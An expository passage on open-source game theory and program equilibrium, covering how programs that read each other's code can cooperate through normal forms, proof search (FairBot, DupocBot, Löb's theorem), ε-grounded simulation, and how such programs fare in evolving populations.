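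A test can accept more harmless rewrites if it converts both programs to a normal form before comparing them, for example by replacing variable names with numbers in order of appearance and always putting the "equal" branch first. If every rewriting step preserves behaviour, two programs with the same normal form behave the same, so this doesn't let any mimics in. But each step removes only one kind of difference. Quines are harder to handle because they store their own text in a quoted string. Renaming a variable changes both the string and the working code, so a method that leaves quoted strings alone will still find a difference. The players also have to agree on the method, because two programs that use different normal forms may reject each other for that reason alone.

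A program could accept any text on a list or any text that fits a template, instead of a single text. Barasz and colleagues say this patch leaves cooperation brittle, since the program's author has to decide in advance which programs to accept and check that every program on the list would cooperate in return. Lists also go out of date, because adding an entry changes the program's own text, and programs that list the old version no longer accept it.

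A complete repair would compare what two programs do, regardless of how they are written, but no program can do this in every case. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether a program has a given property if the property concerns only what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. Making the same moves as CliqueBot is such a property.

Even if every program in the game always stops, no method can recognise all of CliqueBot's equivalents. For any calculation *P*, we can write a variant of CliqueBot that counts the characters in its counterpart's text and runs *P* for that many steps. If *P* finishes within those steps, the variant makes the opposite of CliqueBot's move. Otherwise, it makes the same move. The variant always stops, and it matches CliqueBot against every possible counterpart if and only if *P* never finishes. A method that always recognised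 CliqueBot's equivalents could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

If program length is limited, the question is decidable in principle, because a test could try every possible counterpart. But there are more than 10¹⁹⁷ texts of just 100 ordinary keyboard characters. A practical test can't try them all, so if it rejects every mimic, it will also reject some harmless variants.

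The inspector only needs to know whether the counterpart will cooperate with it in this one encounter, so it doesn't need to establish full equivalence. FairBot tries to prove that the counterpart will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot cooperates even with versions of itself in other programming languages, contrary to Glass's claim that rewording also defeats recognition by proof.

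### Reordered and retrained neural networks

An exact-copy rule is easier to satisfy among AI systems than among human programmers, because copies of one trained model can have identical weights without any discussion between their users. Oesterheld told Filan that having several copies of a program is quite normal, and gave the example of two copies of GPT-4 playing a game. If the files differ, however, harmless rewriting becomes a problem again, on a much larger scale.

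Consider a small network with one layer of four hidden units. Each unit multiplies the inputs *x* by its weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and applies a fixed function *f*. The network then multiplies each unit's result by another weight, *v*, and adds the four products:

output = *v*₁*f*(*w*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *v*₂*f*(*w*₂*x* + *b*₂) + *v*₃*f*(*w*₃*x* + *b*₃) + *v*₄*f*(*w*₄*x* + *b*₄)

Swapping two units, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the sum. Four units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If no two units are the same, that gives 24 different weight files that behave the same way, and an exact-copy rule accepts only one of them. If all 24 were equally common, a network that used this rule would earn 2/24, or about 0.08, on average. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orders.

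A normal form can handle reordering by sorting the units, say by the size of *b*, but sorting doesn't remove other harmless changes. Many networks use a function *f* that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In such a network, doubling a unit's *w* and *b* and halving its *v* changes the file but not the output.

These equalities hold exactly in ordinary arithmetic, but computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the output. Engineers also round the weights to save memory, which changes most of the numbers in the file. Suppose a network cooperates when its output is above 0. An output of 0.8 will probably stay above 0 after rounding, but an output of 0.001 might become −0.002, and the network would then defect. Whether rounding is harmless depends on how close the network's outputs come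 to 0 in the situations it will meet.

Retraining goes further, because its purpose is usually to change behaviour. Even a few small steps alter much of the file, so an exact-copy rule rejects the new version whether or not its behaviour changed. If two agents start as identical copies and one owner installs an update, they stop cooperating. A more tolerant rule would need a limit on how much change to allow. Oesterheld told Filan that a harmless deviation should still leave both sides with a decent payoff, but that it is unclear how to treat a program that cooperates 95% of the time. He added that researchers have not usually formalised this kind of robustness. Against such a program, a counterpart that always cooperates averages 1.85, far more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection. The program itself averages 2.05, slightly more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating, so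 tolerating its occasional defections gives it an incentive to defect.

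## Checking what a program does by proof and by simulation

A program can try to determine its counterpart's next move by searching for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate, or by running the counterpart to see what it does. Unlike text comparison, these methods don't depend on spacing or variable names. But both seem circular when the counterpart uses the same method.

### Waiting for a proof

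FairBot cooperates only when it can prove in Peano Arithmetic that its counterpart will cooperate. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the counterpart does cooperate in those cases, so FairBot never gets −1.

FairBot's counterpart can't get more than 2, because a higher payoff would require defecting while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other, but it is not obvious that they do. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches look certain to fail.

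Almost everyone reasons this way at first. Critch reports that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question all got it wrong at first. He and his colleagues later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion. They usually reasoned that a proof would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. But a proof can avoid this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself.

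### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for the statement "Peano Arithmetic has a proof of P". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is as follows:

if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Peano Arithmetic can prove the condition □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true", only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", Löb's theorem would give a proof of the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

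For FairBots, the conditional is provable because their code makes it true. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two separately written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first program cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B. Both facts follow from the code, and Peano Arithmetic can prove them.
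2. Together they imply that if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so if "A and B" is provable, A and B are both provable.
4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
6. Proofs of A and B therefore exist. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other, and both cooperate.

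The argument does not require the programs' texts to match. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots cooperate even when their proof systems contradict each other, provided that the systems share a core strong enough for the argument.

The self-reference is in the proof of Löb's theorem, which starts by constructing a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence is provable, then P". If Ψ has a proof, Peano Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of P. Thus □Ψ → □P, and since we assumed □P → P, it follows that □Ψ → P. This is what Ψ means, so we have proved Ψ. Since Ψ is provable, P follows.

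Critch and colleagues admit that this may be unsatisfying, because Ψ is hard to relate to anything the programs do. They also study a program called CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), whose cooperation with its own copy is easier to follow. CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its counterpart cooperates. When it meets a copy of itself, both halves of this conditional describe the same move, so the proof is trivial. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because if it cooperates and the conditional is true, its counterpart cooperates.

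### Searches with a limit

FairBot, as defined, may never finish its search, because no general method can determine whether a statement has a proof. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols and defects if none shows that its counterpart will cooperate. The limit can make DupocBot miss a proof, but it still cooperates only when it finds a valid one, so it is unexploitable for every *k*.

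Löb's theorem does not account for the length of proofs, so Critch proved a version that does. It shows that two DupocBots cooperate if their limits on proof length are large enough, even if the limits differ. The result applies to any program that cooperates whenever it can find a short enough proof that its counterpart cooperates, provided that its limit increases with the length of the counterpart's code. The increase is useful because proofs about longer programs tend to be longer.

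Searching every possible text in order would take far too long, since an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 symbols. Critch and colleagues answer that the order of the search makes no difference to the result. If both programs start with the known proof that DupocBots cooperate, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. This works only for counterparts that the program's author foresaw. Others would need the kind of guided search that existing proof software uses. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots could then finish on an ordinary computer, but they leave the question open.

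Proofs can also handle programs that cooperate only some of the time. In one variant, a program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with at least that probability. When two such programs with *q* = 0.95 meet, both cooperate at least 90% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.9.

### What goes wrong when cooperation is the default

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it can prove that its counterpart will defect. When *k* is large, two CupodBots defect against each other, whereas two DupocBots cooperate. CupodBot seems the more generous of the two, and Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect it to achieve mutual cooperation more easily.

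Löb's theorem explains both results, because the proof works the same way whether the move is called "cooperate" or "defect". If two programs each search for a proof that the other will make a certain move, and make that move when they find one, both will make it. Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy and said that one should set up the good prophecy rather than the bad one.

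Duclaux and colleagues proved that when a DupocBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit *k*, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every *k*. Their proof uses the symmetry between the two moves.

1. Their proof system represents the moves by two symbols, C and D, and its axioms treat both alike. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
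2. Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse.
3. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping the symbols in that proof gives a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot looks for. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. This is impossible if the system is sound.
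5. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move.

DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result for large *k*, but they couldn't use the symmetry argument because their proof checker wasn't guaranteed to treat the letters C and D alike. Duclaux and colleagues built a system with that guarantee, proved the result for that particular system, and verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step.

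CupodBot loses even though it has read DupocBot's complete, genuine code and its proof system proves only true statements. The false premise is that CupodBot's test is sound. A higher limit protects CupodBot from a program that always defects, but raising both programs' limits together never protects it from DupocBot. DupocBot therefore fits the definition of a mimic, although nothing in its code is designed to deceive.

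The table shows the row program's payoff when *k* is large.

| | DupocBot | CupodBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| CupodBot | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four counterparts. Critch and colleagues conclude that human institutions should change any policy resembling CupodBot's into one resembling DupocBot's before they make their inner workings public. Institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other may stop cooperating once they understand each other better.

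### Cooperators that DupocBot rejects

DupocBot's default keeps it safe but also makes it defect against some programs that would cooperate. If the limit is too short for any useful proof, DupocBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, and two DupocBots get 0 each. Even a longer limit may not be enough for what Critch and colleagues call "spaghetti code", which is too tangled to analyse efficiently. If such a program cooperates regardless and DupocBot defects, the program gets −1. Anyone writing a cooperative program therefore has a reason to make its cooperation easy to verify.

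Proving what a program will do can be hard even when its code is easy to read. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its counterpart's code is exactly CupodBot's. No such proof exists for DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. But DupocBot can confirm this only by proving that CupodTrollBot's search for a proof fails, and both programs are limited to proofs of *k* symbols.

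When a search for a proof of at most *k* symbols fails, a proof of the resulting default move may not fit within *k* symbols. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of a false statement. The search therefore fails, and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must be longer than *k* symbols, because the search would have found any proof that fit.

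Proving that a search fails can therefore take more symbols than the search allows, and nobody knows how many more in general. That depends on the open problem of how long a proof must be to show that a logical system contains no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. If the proof fits within DupocBot's limit, DupocBot and CupodTrollBot both cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot is certain to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues usually assume that the proof doesn't fit, but they present this as a convention and repeat their main analysis with the opposite assumption.

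### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, and PrudentBot gets 3. They differ because PrudentBot has a second check, which requires a proof that the counterpart would defect against a program that always defects.

FairBot passes the second check because it defects against a constant defector, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it does. FairBot defects only because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't rule out such a proof. For this check, PrudentBot uses a stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, PrudentBot wouldn't cooperate even with its own copy.

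Barasz and colleagues also show that, in the class of proof-based programs they study, a program needs some check involving a third program if it is to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and still defect against unconditional cooperators.

It is less clear whether exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. Oesterheld told Filan that nobody would want to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But a program from someone who knows the theory might be part of an elaborate plan. Its author could choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. Oesterheld also pointed out that PrudentBot's check doesn't quite test whether the counterpart would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected.

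### Running the counterpart

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that proofs about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible to find. Running a program, however, doesn't require understanding it. The simplest way to use simulation is to run the counterpart with one's own code as its input and copy the move it makes. But if two programs do this to each other, neither ever finishes running.

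In 2019, Oesterheld published a repair called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability. It cooperates with probability ε without looking at the counterpart. Otherwise, it runs the counterpart against itself and copies the result:

```python
def move(other):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(other, my_source)
```

When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that ends, with probability 1, when one of them cooperates without simulating the other. The program that simulated it copies that move, as does every program before it in the chain, so both players cooperate.

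To find its average length, let *N* be the average number of program runs, including the first. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind:

*N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, so *N* = 1/ε

If ε is 0.01, the chain averages 100 runs. The average number of simulations is one lower, because the first run isn't a simulation.

Two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium only if ε isn't too large. Suppose that one player switches to a program that cooperates with the grounded FairBot with probability *p*. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Since a player gains 3 when its counterpart cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, the switching player's average payoff is

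3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*

This is 2 when *p* is 1 and 3ε when *p* is 0. Cooperating more often increases the payoff if 2 − 3ε is positive, so the player does best to cooperate every time in that case and to defect every time if it is negative. The pair is therefore in equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3, which matches the condition in Oesterheld. The players can use different values of ε, and one can use 0 as long as the other's is positive.

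Unlike FairBot, the grounded version can lose to a defector, because it sometimes cooperates without checking what the other program does. The table shows its results against a program that always defects, and the average number of runs when two grounded FairBots meet.

| ε | Grounded FairBot's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | Average runs between two grounded FairBots |
|---|---|---|---|
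| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | −0.67 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 1.25 |

Halving ε halves the loss but doubles the average length of the chain. Filan thought it wasteful for the programs to keep running each other, since the work needed to apply Löb's theorem doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Oesterheld replied that a good compiler might avoid most of these runs. It could recognise that each program only copies the next one and conclude, without running the chain, that both cooperate.

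### When one program proves and the other simulates

The players don't need to use the same method to cooperate. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that DupocBot, CIMCIC, the grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot cooperate with one another, and that every pair of them is in equilibrium.

When DupocBot plays the grounded FairBot, DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates. The grounded FairBot cooperates if DupocBot does, because it either cooperates without checking DupocBot's move or copies that move. So if the grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so DupocBot finds the proof and both programs cooperate. Oesterheld ignores limits on proof length for simplicity, so the result assumes that DupocBot's limit is large enough.

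The original PrudentBot would reject the grounded FairBot, which isn't certain to defect against a constant defector because it cooperates with probability ε. Oesterheld's modified version accepts a counterpart that defects against the constant defector with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, a PrudentBot that requires 90% will cooperate, but one that requires 95% will defect.

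Two people can therefore write such programs without agreeing on a text or even a method, but they still have to allow for each other's settings.

### Three or more players

Simulation becomes harder when each program has several counterparts. With three players, a grounded program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than 1, so the expected number of runs grows with each level of simulation. With ε at 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 more, and the tenth level contains about 357 runs on average.

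A program could simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player. If it sees player 2 defect, player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or may only be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection in another simulation.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves the problem by making all the simulations stop together. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program makes its opening move without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it removes that number and simulates every program on the rest of the sequence, and each simulated program follows the same rule. The simulations all stop at the first number below ε. A program can also remove more numbers to look further back, as if reading the history of a repeated game. The number of runs still grows very quickly, but most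 are duplicates, so a program that stores and reuses the results has a finite average running time.

With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve almost everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Any payoffs the players could reach together, including by coordinating their random choices, are possible in equilibrium as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it to by punishing it.

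Without shared random numbers, each program has to run its simulations with its own, so the simulated actions may differ from what the others actually do. The paper illustrates this with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to take more may get 14, but the other two can hold him to 9 if they both hire lawyers. Suppose one pirate defects with probability ¾. Each of the others' simulations shows a defection ¾ of the time, but independently, so they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The defector then averages 10.75. If they punished him by defecting instead, he would still average about 10.66, so cooperation by all three isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

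The paper proves that no simulation-based program can achieve the full folk theorem without shared random numbers. But the theorem holds without them, for payoffs strictly above the punishment level, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this form, but the pirates' game doesn't, because the effect of hiring a lawyer depends on what the others do.

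### Testing against a dummy opponent

Chains of simulations arise because the inspector runs the counterpart against the inspector's own code. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post from August 2026, describes an attempt to avoid this by using a dummy, a simple program that stands in for the inspector. The post calls a program nice if it won't try to exploit a counterpart that it believes will cooperate. In the first test for niceness, the inspector runs the counterpart against a dummy that always cooperates. If the counterpart cooperates with the dummy, the inspector cooperates with the counterpart.

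The grounded FairBot passes the test quickly, but so does a mimic that the post also describes. The mimic runs its opponent with nothing in place of a counterpart's program. The dummy never looks at its counterpart, so it returns "cooperate", and the mimic cooperates with it and passes. When the mimic runs the tester, the tester tries to run the missing program and crashes. The mimic catches the error and defects, so in the real game it gets 3 and the tester gets −1.

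A program that can read its opponent's code can always tell a dummy from the tester, so fixing this trick wouldn't help. The grounded FairBot avoids the problem by running the counterpart against the grounded FairBot's own code. The counterpart receives the same text in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't use the text to tell which one it is in.

PrudentBot's second check also uses a dummy, the constant defector, but a misleading result does less harm there. If a program cooperates with everyone except constant defectors, PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. PrudentBot still can't be exploited, because its first check covers the counterpart's move against PrudentBot itself.

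In the post's second attempt, the tester edits a copy of the counterpart's code, replacing every simulation of the tester with the answer "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited program could still defect. A mimic can exploit this too. It simulates the tester playing against a program that always defects, and cooperates only if the tester would cooperate. The edit replaces that simulation with "cooperate", so the mimic passes the check. In the real game, the simulation returns "defect", and the mimic defects.

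The author's fix is to replace only simulations of how the tester treats the counterpart itself. But the tester then fails to recognise its own copy. The copy inspects code instead of running such a simulation, so the edit changes nothing, the analysis reaches no conclusion, and both copies defect.

Even a correct judgement that a program is nice may not lead to mutual cooperation. The post's example is BudgetBot, which simulates its counterpart for up to one second and copies its move, or defects if time runs out. The tester cooperates because it finds that BudgetBot is nice, but BudgetBot may run out of time while simulating the tester and defect.

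BudgetBot can run out of time against a grounded FairBot too. If each round of mutual simulation takes a hundredth of a second and ε is 0.01, the chain lasts more than 100 rounds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case BudgetBot defects. Raising ε to 0.1 reduces this probability to about 3 in 100,000, but it also raises a constant defector's average payoff against the grounded FairBot from 0.03 to 0.3.

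## What happens to a population once mimics fail

A program that defects against FairBot earns 0, so mimics can't spread among FairBots the way they spread among Robson's handshakers. But this protection lasts only while the population keeps its FairBots, and they face competition from CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates and checks nothing. Researchers call a program that always defects DefectBot.

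### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

Suppose a few members of an all-FairBot population switch to CooperateBot. Every encounter still ends in mutual cooperation, so both programs earn 2 and selection favours neither. Glass points out that nothing maintains the conditional rule, and that each CooperateBot raises what a future defector could earn.

Once mimics fail, chance alone can change the mix of programs. If each new program copies a randomly chosen existing one, the descendants of a single CooperateBot among 99 FairBots have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing all the others. PrudentBot only delays this. A CooperateBot among PrudentBots earns −1 and dies out, but a FairBot among them earns 2, as they do. A population of PrudentBots can therefore drift to FairBots and then to CooperateBots.

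Let *c*, *f* and *d* be the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot. Their average payoffs are

CooperateBot: 2(*c* + *f*) − *d*
FairBot: 2(*c* + *f*)
DefectBot: 3*c*

While defectors are rare, the two cooperative programs each earn about 2, so defectors spread only if *c*, the share of members who cooperate without checking, is above two thirds. A population can therefore keep defectors from spreading with just over a third of its members checking.

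If *c* passes two thirds, the defectors succeed only temporarily, because they earn only from CooperateBots and drive them out. FairBot earns more than DefectBot as soon as *c* falls below 2*f*. In the growth model used earlier for the handshake, the ratio *c*/*f* shrinks at the rate *d*, and *d*/*f* grows at the rate *c* − 2*f*. The quantity *d*/*f* + *c*/*f* − 2 ln(*c*/*f*) therefore stays constant, which determines how far each outbreak of defectors goes.

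| CooperateBot's share when a few defectors arrive | DefectBot's highest share | FairBot's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | no outbreak | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | nearly 1 |

In this model, FairBot's share never falls during an outbreak, so the greater danger is losing FairBot to drift beforehand. If a finite population has no FairBots left when a defector appears, DefectBot takes over. A single new FairBot then earns 0, as the defectors do, until it meets another FairBot.

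### Simulations with a fixed set of programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection among eight programs that could read one another completely, using the same payoffs as here. The eight included CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and TitForTatBot, which runs its counterpart against CooperateBot and copies the counterpart's move. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

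DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 runs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived. These three programs cooperate with one another, so once the other programs have died out, each earns 2 and their shares stop changing.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated every equilibrium of the eight-program game. DupocBot has a share of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative one, and no other program appears in all of them. The figure comes from two programs that would otherwise invade. DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two. OBot, which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot. If *t* is TitForTatBot's share, keeping both invaders out requires

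3*c* ≤ 2 and 2*c* + 3*t* ≤ 2

The mixture with the least DupocBot has *c* = 2/3 and *t* = 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DupocBot. Without TitForTatBot, it needs a third of the population, the same threshold as for FairBot above.

Adding two "troll" programs, CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, made full cooperation slightly less certain. DupocTrollBot singles out DupocBot the way CupodTrollBot singles out its target, and it cooperates with every other program, even DefectBot. With ten programs in total, 97.5% of the starting mixtures reached full cooperation. Some of the others were still at full defection when the simulation ended. In those cases, DupocTrollBot had given DefectBot an advantage over DupocBot, and DupocBot became so rare that it hardly ever met another copy of itself.

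Adding two more programs restored the figure to 100%. One was CIMCIC, which makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs. DupocTrollBot checks for one particular text, so it cooperates with CIMCIC even though CIMCIC behaves much like its target, DupocBot. In another check, the researchers returned to the original eight programs and reversed their assumption about the unsolved question of proof length. Full cooperation then followed from 95.9% of the starting mixtures.

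These results show that conditional cooperators can beat a varied set of rivals, but they give little evidence about what happens afterwards. The model has no random drift or mutation, so it can't show CooperateBot slowly replacing DupocBot after the defectors are gone. Nearly every starting mixture also contains a fair number of each program, but a new kind of cooperator would usually start out rare.

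The fixed library is another limitation. Duclaux and colleagues kept it small because adding programs that always do worse than some alternative wouldn't change the equilibria. But a well-chosen addition can change which equilibrium a population reaches, as the trolls did. More generally, Glass points out that for any strategy, someone could write another that recognises it exactly and treats it differently, so no strategy is best against every possible opponent.

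### When checking has a cost

Drift is slow because CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same. If checking reduces FairBot's payoff at all, selection favours CooperateBot. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) uses the term "second-order freeriding" for the same problem in punishment experiments, where some people cooperate but leave others to bear the cost of punishing defectors.

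Suppose each level of proof search reduces a program's payoff by ε. FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε because its second check requires reasoning about what Peano Arithmetic can prove. The table shows the row program's payoff.

| | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| FairBot | 2 − ε | 2 − ε | 2 − ε | −ε |
| PrudentBot | 3 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | −2ε |
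| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best reply to FairBot is now CooperateBot, which gets the same cooperation without losing ε to a search. All-FairBot is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however small ε is. DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and itself. If each player has to choose a single program from these four, mutual defection is the only equilibrium left.

By the same argument, none of the fully cooperative equilibria that Duclaux and colleagues found would remain an equilibrium if using DupocBot or TitForTatBot reduced a player's payoff by even 0.01 per encounter. A player in any of them could do better by switching to CooperateBot. If everyone switched, DefectBot would earn 3.

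Nearly full cooperation can survive in a mixture of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. Let *p* be PrudentBot's share. CooperateBot saves ε compared with FairBot but gets 3 less whenever it meets PrudentBot, so the two earn the same when 3*p* = ε. PrudentBot pays ε more than FairBot but gains 1 extra from each CooperateBot, so these two earn the same when *c* = ε. The equilibrium shares are

CooperateBot ε, PrudentBot ε/3, FairBot 1 − 4ε/3

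With ε at 0.03, the population is 3% CooperateBot, 1% PrudentBot and 96% FairBot. All three average 1.97, the same as they would earn if everyone used FairBot. DefectBot would average only 3ε, or 0.09. The mixture is an equilibrium as long as 3ε is no more than 2 − ε, so ε can be at most 0.5.

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBots, which makes checking a counterpart's policy worthwhile for every other program. Its gains from that exploitation offset its extra search. No further program has to punish the FairBots for failing to punish CooperateBots.

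Other proof-based programs of the kind that Barasz and colleagues study can't do better than PrudentBot against this mixture. None can exploit FairBot or PrudentBot, so at best they cooperate with both and exploit CooperateBot, as PrudentBot already does. A program that needs less computation would have to do this with one level of search, which isn't enough. Peano Arithmetic can't rule out that it proves its own inconsistency, in which case it would also prove that FairBot cooperates with everyone. A single level of search would then find the same things about FairBot as about CooperateBot. So if a one-level program defects against CooperateBot, Peano Arithmetic can't prove that the program cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot defects against it.

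However, the mixture is unstable under selection. When PrudentBots are rare, CooperateBots multiply, which gives PrudentBots more to exploit. PrudentBots then multiply until CooperateBots become scarce, and FairBots, which need less computation, replace the PrudentBots. With ε at 0.03, a small disturbance grows by about 7% each cycle. In informal simulations with similar payoffs, most starting mixtures ended in wide cycles. In these cycles, FairBots made up nearly the whole population most of the time, and there were very few defectors.

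DefectBot earns more than PrudentBot only if FairBots and PrudentBots together make up less than ε of the population. In a finite population, a wide cycle could still eliminate one of the three programs by chance. Recovery from full defection is also harder when checking lowers a program's payoff, because FairBots among DefectBots earn 2*f* − ε and need a share above ε/2 to spread, which is 1.5% of the population at ε = 0.03.

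### Refusing those who subsidise defectors

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would cooperate with a defector. Glass studies the general form of this rule among written strategies for the dictator game. An exploiter takes all the money from a strategy that shares with it, and a subsidiser shares with an exploiter. A first-order deterrent takes from every exploiter, and a second-order deterrent also takes from every subsidiser.

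Glass proves that one second-order deterrent is enough to put an unconditional cooperator at a disadvantage. The proposition assumes a group of conditional cooperators who share with one another, with the deterrent and with the unconditional cooperator. The deterrent shares with the group. The proof compares the unconditional cooperator with any member of the group:

1. The unconditional cooperator shares with everyone, so it saves nothing by refusing defectors or subsidisers.
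2. The second-order deterrent takes from the unconditional cooperator but shares with the group member, so the unconditional cooperator receives at least one share fewer.
3. Its total payoff is therefore lower by at least the value of one share.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, receiving cooperation is worth 3. If second-order deterrents make up a share *e* of an otherwise cooperative population, CooperateBot averages 2 − 3*e*, while conditional cooperators average 2 minus ε, the payoff they lose by checking. Checking is therefore worthwhile if 3*e* is greater than ε, the same threshold as for PrudentBot in the mixture above.

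Read literally, though, the definitions contradict the proposition's assumptions. The second-order deterrent takes from an unconditional cooperator that shares with it, so the deterrent is itself an exploiter. That makes the conditional cooperators who share with the deterrent subsidisers, so it would have to take from them too. The definitions need an exception for justified refusals. Glass notes that the successful norms in models of reputation have such an exception, under which withholding help from someone with a bad reputation doesn't damage one's own. PrudentBot avoids the problem because it checks only how its counterpart treats one fixed program, DefectBot.

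Even with this exception, the rule punishes the programs most willing to cooperate. It would still punish them when no defectors are left to benefit from their cooperation.

### Protecting unconditional cooperators

Under a different norm, agents accept unconditional cooperators and punish anyone who exploits them. Glass defines a version in which a protector treats each counterpart as that counterpart would treat an unconditional cooperator. The program TitForTatBot implements this norm.

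Exploiting CooperateBot means losing the cooperation of the TitForTatBots that protect it. PrudentBot gains 1 more than FairBot from each CooperateBot it meets, but it gets 0 instead of 2 from each TitForTatBot. If we ignore the resources used in searching, PrudentBot does better than FairBot only if there are more than twice as many CooperateBots as TitForTatBots. Glass's condition would put the ratio at three to one with these payoffs, because it doesn't count the loss PrudentBot avoids by defecting against TitForTatBot in return.

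This norm has the same weakness as the test with a dummy opponent, because it bases cooperation on how a counterpart treats someone else. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot.

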